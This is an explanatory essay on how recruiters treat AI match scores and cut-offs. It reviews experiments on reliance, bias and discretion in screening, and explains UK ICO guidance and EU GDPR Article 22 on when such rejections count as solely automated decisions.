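Professional recruiters might be harder to sway. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 of them through a freelancing website to review 44 applications each for a software engineering job. The recruiters decided whether each applicant was good enough at maths for an interview. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that includes a maths test, so Dell'Acqua could check every decision against the applicant's test score, which studies of hiring can rarely do.

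The recruiters were randomly assigned to work without AI or with a tool that was right about 75%, 85% or nearly 100% of the time. Those with a tool knew how accurate it was. After four applications without AI, they practised with the tool on eight more and learned after each one whether they had been right. The results come from the remaining 32 applications. More accurate recruiters earned a larger bonus.

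| | No AI | 75% accurate | 85% accurate | Nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |

The paper's best-known finding is that recruiters did worse with the 85% tool than with the 75% one. But the share of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance (*p* is about 0.5). Dell'Acqua also used a second measure, planned in advance, that gave recruiters more credit for correct decisions they were confident about. The group with the 75% tool scored about 0.2 points higher on that ten-point scale (*p* is 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis).

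The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 85% tool spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no tool, while the less accurate tool made recruiters spend about ten seconds longer on each one, so "falling asleep" isn't quite the right description.

Dell’Acqua explains this with a model in which checking takes effort and a more accurate tool makes it less worthwhile. A candidate is suitable with probability $p$, and the tool gives a signal $s$ between 0 and 1. A number $a$, which is at least 1, represents the tool's precision. After seeing the signal, the recruiter estimates the probability that the candidate is suitable as

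$$P = \frac{s^{a-1}p}{s^{a-1}p + (1-s)^{a-1}(1-p)}$$

A correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter. Checking the application takes effort worth $C$ on the same scale and always reveals whether the candidate is suitable, so she checks only if $P$, the probability that the candidate is suitable, lies between $C$ and $1-C$. Suppose half of the candidates are suitable, $C$ is 0.2 and the signal is 0.7. If $a$ is 2, then $P$ is 0.70, so she checks and decides correctly. If $a$ is 3, then $P$ is 0.84, so she advances the candidate without checking, and about 16% of such candidates are unsuitable. Skipping the check is sensible for her given the effort it takes, but the employer loses more from a mistake than she does and might prefer that she checked.

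The assumption that checking reveals the truth is optimistic, since recruiters without AI were right only 72% of the time. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same figures, arguing that for a simple prediction like this one, the employer should remove the recruiters rather than try to keep them alert. The 85% tool would have been right 85% of the time on its own, but recruiters using it were right only about 74% of the time. Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the results on time and effort. One reason for doubt is that the instructions for the two tools also differed in wording. They described the 85% tool as performing "very well" with "a few" mistakes and the 75% tool as performing "well" with "some" mistakes, which could have caused the difference in results.

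Collins is probably right about a task with one measurable criterion and a tool of established accuracy. But a match score seldom comes with evidence that it is right 85% of the time about who will do the job well, and real reviewers may know things about the job that the software doesn't. The results for recruiters who described themselves as experienced in HR are slight evidence of this. With the 75% tool, they were about three percentage points more accurate than similar recruiters without AI, while less experienced recruiters hardly gained. With the nearly perfect tool, the less experienced group gained more, because experienced recruiters were more likely to go against its advice.

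### Right and wrong advice

Dell'Acqua's averages combine cases in which the tool was right with cases in which it was wrong. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022) separated the two kinds of case in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?* They gave 694 French professionals who screen applications an advert for an HR manager and two invented CVs, one that fitted the advert exactly and one that was clearly less suitable. Some participants received no advice. Others received a right or wrong recommendation, either from the head of a recruitment agency or from an algorithm that ranked the two candidates by their match rate.

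The professionals said they trusted the human expert more than the algorithm, but when the algorithm recommended the wrong person, they favoured the unsuitable CV over the suitable one. People's stated trust in software is therefore a poor guide to whether it influences them.

Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux's *Comment l’intelligence artificielle transforme les pratiques de recrutement ?* describes a second experiment, with 746 professionals and a similar pair of CVs. This time, everyone except a control group received advice from both an algorithm and a human expert.

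| Advice | Participants who chose the better CV |
|---|---|
| None | 64.6% |
| Algorithm and expert both right | 79.9% |
| Algorithm right, expert wrong | 59.7% |
| Algorithm wrong, expert right | 50.0% |
| Algorithm and expert both wrong | 48.3% |

Correct advice improved decisions about as much as incorrect advice worsened them. More than a third of the professionals chose the weaker CV when they had no advice, compared with a fifth when both sources were right. If the two sources always agreed and people responded to them as they did here, advice that was right more than about 52% of the time would improve decisions on average. An employer has a reasonable case for showing reviewers a score that is usually right. But when the software misjudges an applicant, the reviewer is less likely to notice that applicant's strengths than if there had been no advice.

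When the expert and the algorithm gave conflicting advice, only the algorithm's mistakes had a statistically significant effect. A correct recommendation from the expert didn't make up for a wrong one from the algorithm, even though participants again reported more trust in the expert. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux suggest that conflicting advice may lead people to put in less effort, and that some participants may have hidden their real opinion of AI because the subject is sensitive. The experiment used only two CVs and one vacancy, so it can't show how a recruiter would treat a score after seeing hundreds of others that day.

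Bad advice did much less harm in an experiment reported in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022). The participants were online crowdworkers, not recruiters. They read eight short professional biographies and had to find the four people who belonged to a given occupation, such as the teachers in a mix of teachers and professors. Some worked alone, while others saw recommendations that came from one of two trained models or were picked at random.

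Working alone, participants found 52% to 61% of the right people, depending on the occupation. They found 61% to 70% with a neural network's recommendations, and 66% to 75% with those of a simpler model based on word counts. Both models did better by themselves, at 78% to 89%, so people again lost part of the benefit by rejecting good advice. Random recommendations made almost no difference.

The last result offers little reassurance, because the participants' own judgement was only slightly better than the 50% expected from choosing four people out of eight by chance, so random advice could hardly make it worse. The comparison between the two models is more useful. The neural network was slightly more accurate on average, but people did better with the simpler model, even though the screen looked the same in both cases. As in Dell'Acqua's experiment, the accuracy of the software alone didn't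 determine how well people did with it. Peng and colleagues also found that some models reduced gender bias in people's choices while others increased it, so an employer can't assume that adding a reviewer will correct biased software or that biased software will always make the reviewer's choices worse.

### Recruiters' accounts of their own control

Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States between September and December 2025 for *Resume-ing Control*, which examines everyday work rather than behaviour in an experimental task. All of them had used generative AI in hiring, and most said that they alone controlled their decisions. One said, "I'm the deciding factor, right?" Another said that his organisation didn't use AI for "real decisions in hiring".

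Some recruiters described accepting a screening tool's decisions with little or no checking. A senior recruiter with ten years' experience used an AI agent that approved about 15% of applicants. She said she could "almost blindly" move those people on to an interview because they had passed the bot. She still felt in control, because she was responsible for the result and the bot did only what she told it to do. Another recruiter compared her office's screening tool to a filter that saved her time and said she didn't need to double-check whom it filtered out. Leaving rejections unchecked is riskier than leaving approvals unchecked, since false rejections rarely come to light.

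One recruiter with a year's experience asked ChatGPT for the percentage match between a résumé and a job description and called the answer "a helpful tip". She may well treat it as one, but it could also influence her more than that description suggests. In the French experiments, professionals said they trusted the algorithm less than a human expert, yet its mistakes still changed their choices.

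Surati and colleagues argue that AI also influences decisions before any score appears, because recruiters use it to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring rubrics, and to summarise interviews. They call AI an "invisible architect". A reviewer who uses a rubric written by the same kind of model to dispute a score is less independent than she may think. One participant said people very rarely go back to the interview transcript behind a summary.

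A high match can also count against an applicant, for reasons that have little to do with whether she can do the job. Several recruiters in the interviews had become suspicious of résumés that matched the advert too well, because applicants can use AI to copy its wording. One treated bold type in a résumé as a warning sign. Some relied on "gut instinct" or on their sense of whether a person would suit the company's culture, which may bring back the biases they hoped AI would remove.

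AI sometimes corrected a recruiter's judgement. One participant had been reluctant to consider an applicant because someone on her team already knew the person. ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant, who did very well on a take-home assessment, and the participant hired her.

Interviews can't show how common any of this is. The researchers contacted 560 people through LinkedIn, and only 19 took part. The other three participants came from personal contacts and referrals. People who agree to discuss their use of AI may be unusually enthusiastic or worried about it.

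For *Algorithmic Hiring in Practice* (2021), Li, Lassiter and colleagues interviewed 15 recruiters and HR professionals in mid-2020. Eight discussed software for finding candidates, and seven discussed software for assessing them. Several of the first group openly resisted the tools. A technical recruiter avoided the automatic suggestions and searched by hand because she had often hired people who were a 75% or 80% fit on paper and then thrived in the job. Another had stopped using such software because he could do the same work himself. But one liked it enough to pay for it himself.

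Those who used assessment scores relied on them more. One interviewee, who had 41 completed tests to review, considered the predicted score the most important result because it gave an order in which to look at people. They also compared the score with a manual evaluation and would have treated a large difference as a problem. This check is useful if the manual evaluation comes first, but if the reviewer has already seen the score, anchoring may hide the difference.

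A talent acquisition manager said he chose the cut-off after looking at the number of assessments and the spread of their scores, and aimed for one that was "relevant from a productivity point of view". An HR consultant with a background in occupational psychology warned against using the scores as a "hard line threshold" and said they should only add to what the employer knew about a candidate. At another company, an HR analyst said that people in the bottom tiers rarely got a review.

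The samples in the two studies differ too much to show that recruiters stopped questioning the software between 2020 and 2025. The recruiters who resisted in 2020 were mostly using search tools, which have no pile of waiting applications to clear, while Surati and colleagues recruited only people who had used generative AI in hiring. The habit of leaving low scorers unread already existed in 2020 among the seven recruiters who used assessment software, who are a closer comparison.

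## What happens when reviewers may depart from the cut-off

The technical recruiter who avoided her software's suggestions may have been right about the imperfect matches she hired, but she never saw how the higher scorers she passed over would have done. Whether employers should let reviewers depart from a cut-off depends on how those two groups compare.

The case for following the score is that it holds everybody to one standard, whereas a reviewer may be tired, prefer people like herself, or change her mind between applications about what matters. The case for discretion is that the score covers only what the software can read. A reviewer might know that a "coordinator" at a certain firm does a manager's work, see that the software has misread a date, or realise that someone who ran a family shop for ten years has done plenty of payroll. Paul Meehl, a psychologist who compared formulas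 with expert judgement in the 1950s, gave the classic example. A formula may give a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore that figure.

Hardly anyone would follow the formula in that case. People disagree about how often a reviewer who departs from a score has learned something comparable.

### Exceptions to a colour-coded job test

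*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) covers 15 firms that hired for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms' main problem was turnover. The median worker stayed only 99 days, including several weeks of paid training.

Applicants took an online test of technical skills, personality, cognitive skills and responses to job scenarios. The company that sold the test had compared earlier applicants' answers with their later performance, and its algorithm rated 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red. The firms encouraged their hiring managers to consider the colours but let them hire whomever they preferred. The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare workers hired with and without it. Those hired with it stayed about 25% longer, so the colours contained useful information,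 and at least some managers used it.

The researchers counted an exception each time a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one in the same pool went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. They then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible in that pool:

$$\text{Exception rate} = \frac{H_yU_g + H_r(U_g + U_y)}{\text{maximum possible exceptions}}$$

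Here $H$ is the number of applicants of a given colour whom the manager hired, and $U$ is the number not hired. Suppose six greens, three yellows and a red apply for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and a yellow. The four unhired greens count as four exceptions. The maximum is 19, which would occur if the manager hired the red and two yellows. The exception rate is therefore 4/19, or 21%, close to the real average of 22%.

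In data on 91,000 hires by 445 managers, managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Even among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation above average was associated with stays that were 6% to 7% shorter. The test also lengthened stays less at locations with more exceptions. The gain was about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but only about 9% at those one standard deviation above average.

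A manager might make many exceptions because she knows a lot about the applicants, which would improve her hires, or because she is biased or mistaken about what makes a good worker, which would make them worse. If knowledge were the only reason for exceptions, managers who made more of them should have hired better workers. They hired worse ones, so Hoffman and colleagues infer that bias or error lay behind many of the exceptions. The managers may still have had some useful private information, but it didn't make up for their mistakes.

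The study wasn't an experiment, and the data don't include job offers. If every green applicant turned the job down, a manager who then hired a yellow one would wrongly appear to have made an exception. But the result held in pools with at least as many greens as jobs, where this is less likely. Managers might also have accepted shorter stays in return for faster workers. The researchers had records of output per hour for about a quarter of the hires and found no sign that exceptions improved it.

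They also compared individual applicants. Some applicants whom a manager passed over were hired from the same pool in a later month. Green applicants who had been passed over for a red one stayed 14% longer than the red one did, and yellow applicants stayed 12% longer. Green applicants who had been passed over for a yellow one stayed 4% longer, which could be due to chance. The people hired later may have been the best of those passed over, which would make the managers' exceptions look worse than they were.

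Hoffman and colleagues caution that a manager's own knowledge may be more useful in skilled jobs with complex tasks. The managers in their study generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their hiring mistakes.

### The same facts combined by formula or by judgement

The managers had interviews and CVs as well as the test, so their worse results could have come from bad information or from using good information badly. Older psychological research separates these two explanations. In 2013, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues pooled 17 studies for *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*. Each compared a formula's predictions of performance at work or in education with experts' predictions from the same data. With one possible exception, the formula never had information that the experts lacked.

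The formulas predicted job performance more than 50% better than the experts did, even when the experts knew the job and the organisation. If a reviewer's overall judgement correlated with performance at 0.3, a formula using the same facts might reach about 0.45. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants and a cut-off of 75, about 69 of the 159 people who advance would then be suitable, instead of 55.

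Inconsistent weighting explains much of the difference between judges and formulas. Nadia and Tom, the two applicants for the payroll job, score 72 and 68 under one set of weights and 68 and 72 under the other. A reviewer who unknowingly used the first set for Nadia and the second for Tom would give both of them 72, and both would pass the cut-off of 70. If she swapped the weights, both would get 68 and fail. She might believe that she was responding to each person as an individual. But according to the research that Kuncel and colleagues review, a formula built from a judge's own average weights tends to predict better than the judge. Judges usually add very little insight beyond a weighted sum.

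People are better at gathering information than at combining it, so a reviewer can contribute most by correcting the facts. Suppose Tom's CV leaves out a previous job, and he has eight years of payroll experience, which earns a rating of 90 instead of 50. Under the first set of weights, his score rises from 68 to 88. The reviewer has overruled the original result while holding Tom to the same standard as everyone else.

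These findings concern formulas that treat every applicant the same way, such as a weighted average of set criteria. A language model that reads a CV and generates "75" may not treat them the same way, because nobody has fixed how much weight it gives each criterion. It is therefore unclear whether it should be classed with the formulas or with the experts.

### When the reviewer knows more than the score

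*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) describes recruiters who chose people with lower match scores and got better results. The experiment covered four technical jobs on micro1, a recruitment platform. All 1,108 candidates had completed an interview with an AI system, which asked about the skills for the job and set a short coding task. The researchers then randomly assigned each candidate to one of two groups of recruiters. One group saw the CV and a keyword-based match score. The other also saw a report on the AI interview, with a rating for each skill.

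A hiring manager interviewed the shortlisted candidates without knowing which kind of recruiter had picked them. The recruiters with the report had chosen candidates with weaker match scores, but 46% of their candidates passed, compared with 29% of those chosen by recruiters without the report. The samples were small, so the true difference could plausibly be from 1 to 34 percentage points.

These recruiters knew whether candidates could demonstrate the skills they claimed, which a keyword score can't measure. In a second experiment on the same platform, about 21% of the candidates who completed the AI interview had listed a required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. An independent expert who scored 60 recorded interviews agreed with 96% of the AI's classifications of this kind.

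Two of the researchers are affiliated with micro1, and passing an interview doesn't show that someone will do the job well. Collecting the information also had a drawback, since about three-quarters of the applicants invited to the AI interview never completed it. Because the information came from another automated tool, the experiment supports learning more about applicants before departing from a score, but it doesn't show that recruiters' intuition about the same CV is better than the score.

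Reviewers can also catch faulty scores if they have the underlying facts. At a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania, for example, staff saw a risk score for each case alongside other information about it, and a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. A hiring manager who rejects the red candidates without opening their answers has no information that could reveal such a fault.

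### Engineers whom recruiters had rejected

In a field experiment at a large company that was hiring software engineers, Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, found that reviewers did worst with candidates who had unusual careers. Reviewers might have been expected to do best with these candidates, because a model trained on typical careers could misjudge them.

The company had trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand past applications to predict who would receive a job offer. It then scored about 40,000 new applicants and flagged the roughly 800 whose estimated chance was at least 10%. The company chose 10% partly because its staff could handle that many extra interviews. Half of the flagged applicants, chosen at random, automatically got an interview. The other half went to the usual recruiters, who didn't know about the algorithm. The interviewers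 didn't know about the experiment.

The recruiters would have interviewed about half of the flagged applicants and rejected about 30%. The rest withdrew. Comparing the two halves therefore shows how the applicants whom recruiters would have rejected performed when interviewed. About 37% of these applicants passed, and they were 14% more likely to pass than applicants whom both the algorithm and the recruiters approved. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer, and those who joined were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive on measures such as lines of code.

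Many of the people who accounted for these gains had no degree from an elite university, no referral or no previous experience. When recruiters rejected applicants the algorithm had flagged, they most often gave lack of qualifications as the reason. Cowgill also combined the recruiters' judgement with the algorithm's output, and the best prediction put nearly all the weight on the algorithm. He found no group of applicants for whom the recruiters did better than the algorithm.

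According to Cowgill, a model trained on recruiters' decisions could outperform the recruiters because their inconsistency gave it varied examples to learn from. Suppose graduates of little-known colleges pass the interview 60% of the time and graduates of famous ones only 20%. Recruiters choosing between one candidate from each group pick the graduate of the little-known college 30% of the time. In the training data, 18% of graduates of little-known colleges (30% × 60%) and 14% of graduates of famous ones (70% × 20%) then receive offers, so the algorithm learns to prefer little-known colleges. But if recruiters picked the little-known college only 20% of the time, the figures would be 12% for little-known colleges and 16% for famous ones. The algorithm would then always choose the famous college and do worse than the recruiters, who sometimes made the better choice.

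The cut-off in this experiment could only help applicants, because those who scored below 10% went to the recruiters as usual. The results are therefore a reason to limit reviewers' power to reject high scorers, but not to reject low scorers automatically, which the experiment didn't test. Caution is also sensible because the 2020 draft leaves some of its comparison figures blank, and Cowgill (2023) still listed it as a working paper in his CV.

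*A Brave New World of Hiring* reports a similar result from a field experiment with recorded interviews, in which an AI assessment predicted applicants' later success in the labour market substantially better than human recruiters did.

### Gender balance at Jobindex

An employer may want reviewers to correct a score's effect on different groups as well as its mistakes about individuals. At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people about vacancies. Since 2023, software has recommended 100 candidates for each job before the recruiter starts searching, and the recruiter can check the list or skip it.

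In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 jobs over 27 months and calculated an impact ratio for women compared with men.

| Source of the candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| The software's top recommendations, with no recruiter involved | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who checked the list, all contacts | 0.85 |
| Of these, contacts from the list | 0.79 |
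| Of these, contacts from later searches | 0.88 |

Jobindex recruiters who used the software's list contacted a more balanced group than its top recommendations, even though the system hid candidates' names, photos and gender. They then found a still more balanced group through their own searches. In the University of Washington experiment, by contrast, people followed moderately biased recommendations almost exactly. One difference is that the recruiters could look beyond the list, while the participants had to choose from five candidates.

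Kaya and Bogers, one of whom works at Jobindex, conclude that recruiters and software together are fairer than either alone. The evidence that the combination is fairer than the software alone is stronger than the evidence that it is fairer than recruiters alone, because recruiters chose which jobs to use the software's list for. The software's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.71 for the jobs where recruiters checked the list, which implies about 0.68 for the jobs where they skipped it. The two sets of jobs therefore differed before recruiters chose any candidates, which could explain much of the gap between 0.81 and 0.85.

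The ratios also compare the people selected with everyone in the database, whether or not they were qualified for the job. A month with many vacancies for electricians could lower the ratio without any change in how recruiters treat women. Jobindex has no data on who was hired, so the study can't show whether the recruiters' choices were better or worse for employers, though the share of candidates who responded positively was no lower when the group was more balanced.

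In other cases, seeing the score has reduced reviewers' bias. In a field experiment by Avery and others, evaluators rated women lower than men, but the gap closed when they could see the applicants' AI scores. Discretion may therefore make selection more equal or less equal, depending on whether the software or the reviewers are more biased.

### A small amount of control over the formula

A good formula doesn't help if reviewers refuse to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to predict students' test results and paid them for accuracy. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model they knew to be imperfect. Fewer than half chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, but about three-quarters did when they could adjust each one by up to ten points. Those who were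 allowed to adjust the forecasts also made better predictions, because more of them used the model.

People found smaller adjustments almost as attractive as larger ones, and a limit of two points worked about as well as a limit of ten. They seemed to want some influence over the result, but not necessarily much.

An employer could apply the same idea to a cut-off of 75 by letting reviewers change any score by up to five points. In the example of 1,000 applicants, reviewers could then advance any of the 94 people who scored between 70 and 75, but none of the other 747 below the cut-off. This limits the damage a reviewer's whims can do, but it also prevents her from helping someone who scored 40 because the software misread half of his CV. The limit therefore works best if it applies only to changes based on opinion, and reviewers can also correct factual errors and recalculate the score,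 however much it changes.

In a 2021 review of research on evidence-based selection, Marvin Neumann, Susan Niessen and Rob Meijer identify loss of autonomy as one reason decision-makers resist formulas. Another way to give them control is to let them help design the formula. A manager who chooses the weights before anyone applies can use what she knows about the job, and the formula then applies her choice consistently. But she can't anticipate every unusual career, so corrections will still be needed later.

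### How much deference a match score deserves

When a reviewer and a score disagree, the best compromise depends on how well each of them predicts performance. If $r_s$ is the score's correlation with performance, $r_h$ the reviewer's, and $r_{sh}$ the correlation between the two, then with all three on a common scale, the best weight for the score is

$$\beta_s = \frac{r_s - r_h r_{sh}}{1 - r_{sh}^2}$$

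The reviewer's weight follows from the same formula with $r_s$ and $r_h$ swapped. Suppose the reviewer's judgement correlates at 0.3 with performance and at 0.4 with the score. If the score correlates with performance at 0.5, the best weights are about 0.45 for the score and 0.12 for the reviewer's judgement, so she should rarely depart from the score. If the score correlates with performance at only 0.2, the weights are about 0.10 and 0.26, and she should rarely change her mind because of the score.

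The employers in the main studies had evidence to help them decide whether to defer to their screening tools. The job test at the 15 firms studied by Hoffman and colleagues was based on data about how earlier applicants had performed, and the researchers confirmed that using it led to hires who stayed longer. Cowgill tested his algorithm by interviewing people whom recruiters would have turned away. The usual evidence for a match score is that it detects qualifications or agrees with recruiters, and Zhao and Wei warn that better results on recorded data don't prove better hiring or job performance. An employer that cites the research on job tests to justify deferring to a match score is assuming that the score predicts job outcomes as those tests did, which may not be true.

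Few employers have checked how well their reviewers predict performance, so a lack of evidence for the score is no reason to assume the reviewer is right. Hoffman and colleagues point out that many firms already have the data to repeat their analysis: the applicants' scores, the name of the manager who decided, and how long each hire stayed. But the method works only if some managers make exceptions, so an employer whose software automatically rejects everyone below the cut-off can't use it.

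## When the law treats a cut-off as an automated decision

An employer whose software rejects everyone below a cut-off can claim that a person made the decision, because a person chose the cut-off. The claim sounds stronger if a recruiter clicks the reject button. If the law accepts the claim, the applicant has no right under UK and EU data-protection law to ask for a human to reconsider, because that right covers only solely automated decisions, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement.

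Suppose a recruiter receives the 1,000 scored applications from the earlier example, and her software doesn't reject anyone. She opens only the 159 profiles that score 75 or more, fills the job from those, then selects everybody else and clicks "reject". She never opened 841 of the applications, but she would probably say she made every decision herself.

### The ICO's worked case

Most of the 37 employers that the ICO contacted in 2025 said they thought their software only supported decisions that people made. The ICO concluded that 16 of them were probably making solely automated decisions, and all 16 agreed to act on its recommendations. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* states that the exercise was voluntary and not an audit or investigation, so the figure is the regulator's interpretation of what employers chose to show it.

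The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* works through a typical case. A hiring manager sets the traits or skills the job needs, and a tool gives each candidate a fit score. The tool emails a rejection to everyone below a minimum pass mark, which the ICO counts as a solely automated decision. It then ranks the remaining candidates, and managers interview those at the top. A manager rejects the others by hand without considering every application, and the ICO counts this as solely automated too. Only the choice made after face-to-face interviews falls outside the rules on automated decisions.

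With 1,000 applicants, a pass mark of 75 and 30 interviews, the software would reject 841 people and the manager would reject 129. If she read none of those 129 applications, all 970 rejections would be solely automated, even though she clicked the button for some of them.

The ICO's *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection* counts shortlisting and rejection as recruitment decisions, as well as hiring. An employer therefore can't show that a person decided to reject a candidate who scored 68 just by pointing out that a person chose whom to hire. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), a chapter of its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), warns that an organisation that misidentifies the decision can easily misjudge whether a human was involved in it.

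Having a person choose the cut-off isn't enough to stop the decision from counting as automated. The ICO accepts that managers and psychologists help to configure scoring models, but they do so long before anyone applies, so they can't influence the result for a particular person. A vendor's claim that its product is an aid to human judgement doesn't help much either. *Recruitment Rewired* (2026), by the law firm Kingsley Napley, advises employers not to rely on labels such as "decision support" without checking how the tool works in practice.

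Our recruiter is therefore in the same position as the manager in the worked case. Her 841 unread rejections are solely automated decisions, even though her cut-off of 75 is a habit and not a setting in the software, so the applicant who scored 74 has a legal right to a human review. If she reads and weighs up an application that scored 76 and then rejects it, the decision is hers, and that applicant has already had a human review.

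### Do knock-out questions deserve different treatment?

The ICO excludes knock-out questions from these rules because the software only applies a fixed rule. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, gives another example from the draft guidance, a system that accepts or declines payment cards by type.

A match-score cut-off is a fixed rule, like a screening question about the right to work. Whether a score is at least 75 has a yes/no answer, and a human decided beforehand what follows from each. The difference between the two must lie in how the software obtains the information. An applicant states whether she has the right to work, whereas a scoring tool assesses the quality of her experience from her CV. This assessment is profiling, which data-protection law defines as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as their performance at work.

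That distinction works well for most match scores but poorly for the simplest ones. Suppose an employer asks applicants for the payroll job three yes/no questions and awards 50 points for payroll experience, 30 for spreadsheet skills and 20 for knowledge of tax rules. With a pass mark of 70, an applicant needs payroll experience and at least one of the other two. The employer could reject the same people with a pair of knock-out rules. It would be strange if applicants had a right to human review under the scored version but not under the knock-out rules. The draft guidance doesn't resolve this, because it also states that a system needn't be complex to make automated decisions.

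The ICO's approach is defensible because an applicant who fails a knock-out question knows what the question was and can usually tell why she failed, whereas a score of 68 doesn't tell her why she was rejected. But a question such as "do you have five years' experience?" can require a judgement as debatable as any cut-off. Someone who ran a family shop's payroll for ten years may not know whether to answer yes, and if she answers no, nobody has to reconsider her. An employer could also replace its score with ten strict questions to avoid the safeguards. When the employer chose to impose such requirements, excluding them from the safeguards depends on the ICO's interpretation of the word "decision", which a court might not share.

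### What a reviewer has to do

A tool counts as decision support only if a human decides whether each candidate progresses at each stage. The ICO expects that person to have the authority to change the result and enough training to disagree with the tool. The reviewer must examine the case while they can still affect the outcome, consider the data behind the recommendation, and not give the recommendation disproportionate weight. If several candidates have similar qualifications, the reviewer must choose whom to interview, although they may consider the software's recommendation.

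An employer can document who has permission to override a score, what training they received and whether they opened the application. It is much harder to show how much weight a reviewer gave the score, and the ICO sets no figure for "disproportionate" weight. Participants in the University of Washington experiment could see the résumés but still mostly followed biased recommendations when choosing among similarly qualified candidates, the situation in which the ICO wants a human to choose.

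Opening a profile is therefore necessary but may not be enough. If our recruiter opens all 159 profiles and invites people strictly in order of score, her decisions could still be solely automated. Article 22A of the UK GDPR, the UK's version of the EU's data-protection law, supports this reading because it requires anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful to consider how far profiling produced the decision.

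Mondaq's *AEPD Warns On Use Of AI In Recruitment* describes a formal warning from Spain's data-protection authority, the AEPD, to a company that planned to use AI to score and rank CVs. The warning was a preventive measure, not a penalty. The company had said a human would always make the final decision. The AEPD said that person must be able to assess the score critically and reach an independent conclusion. In guidance published on 7 October 2026, it added that the EU restrictions on automated decisions may still apply if reviewers can't depart from the score.

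### The UK rules since February 2026

The UK's old rules banned solely automated decisions with significant effects unless they were necessary for a contract, required or authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced this ban with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. According to the ICO, an employer can now make such decisions on almost any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests, if it applies the safeguards in Article 22C. It must tell applicants about the decision and let them give their side, contest the result and obtain human intervention.

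An automatic cut-off is therefore lawful in the UK if the employer provides these safeguards and complies with the rest of data-protection law. The ICO tells applicants in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) that an application scoring below a set threshold may be rejected before a human recruiter can review it.

The new rules let employers either read every application or have software reject candidates and then review the rejections that candidates contest. Reading all 1,000 applications for five minutes each would take about 83 hours. If the software rejected the 841 people scoring below 75, and one in twenty of them asked for a review, spending ten minutes on each review would take about seven hours. An employer short of staff therefore has a reason to prefer the second option, but it would correct only the mistakes that somebody complains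 about.

Applicants who don't know a decision was automated can't complain about it. The ICO found that many employers gave only general information about their tools or pointed to another company's privacy policy. They hadn't set up the required safeguards because they didn't think they were making automated decisions. Many had ordinary procedures for contesting a recruitment decision, which the ICO considers a good basis to build on.

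The law still generally prohibits solely automated decisions based even partly on "special category" data, such as information about health, religion or trade union membership. This could affect software that reads whole CVs, because an applicant might mention a long illness to explain a career gap, or list a post in a union. If the software uses that information in her score, the employer needs more than a legitimate interest. According to Inside Privacy, it needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with contractual necessity or legal authority. An employer that can't tell what its language model took into account will struggle to show that it complied.

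Some details of the ICO's position may change. The ICO (2026) consulted on its draft guidance from 31 March to 29 May. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the ICO planned to publish the final version in the summer and that a separate code of practice probably won't take effect until 2027. Regulations in force since 12 May require the ICO to write this code, which courts will have to take into account where relevant. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the ICO was still gathering evidence for the code in October.

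### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The EU has kept the approach the UK abandoned. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on explicit consent. The GDPR's introductory text gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of what the article covers.

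An employer that wants to use an automatic cut-off would most likely rely on contractual necessity. Guidelines that the EU's data-protection authorities adopted in 2018 give this some support, using the example of a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications and can't practically identify suitable candidates without first using software to remove irrelevant applications. The example gives much less support for rejecting a qualified payroll officer who scored 74 in a pool of 1,000 applications, which one person could read in just over two weeks of full-time work.

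In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that the contract exception could apply even when a human could make the decision. The size of the applicant pool would then matter less. *Automated Recruitment*, a December 2026 blog post by the software vendor Privacy Track, still describes the original prohibition and exceptions.

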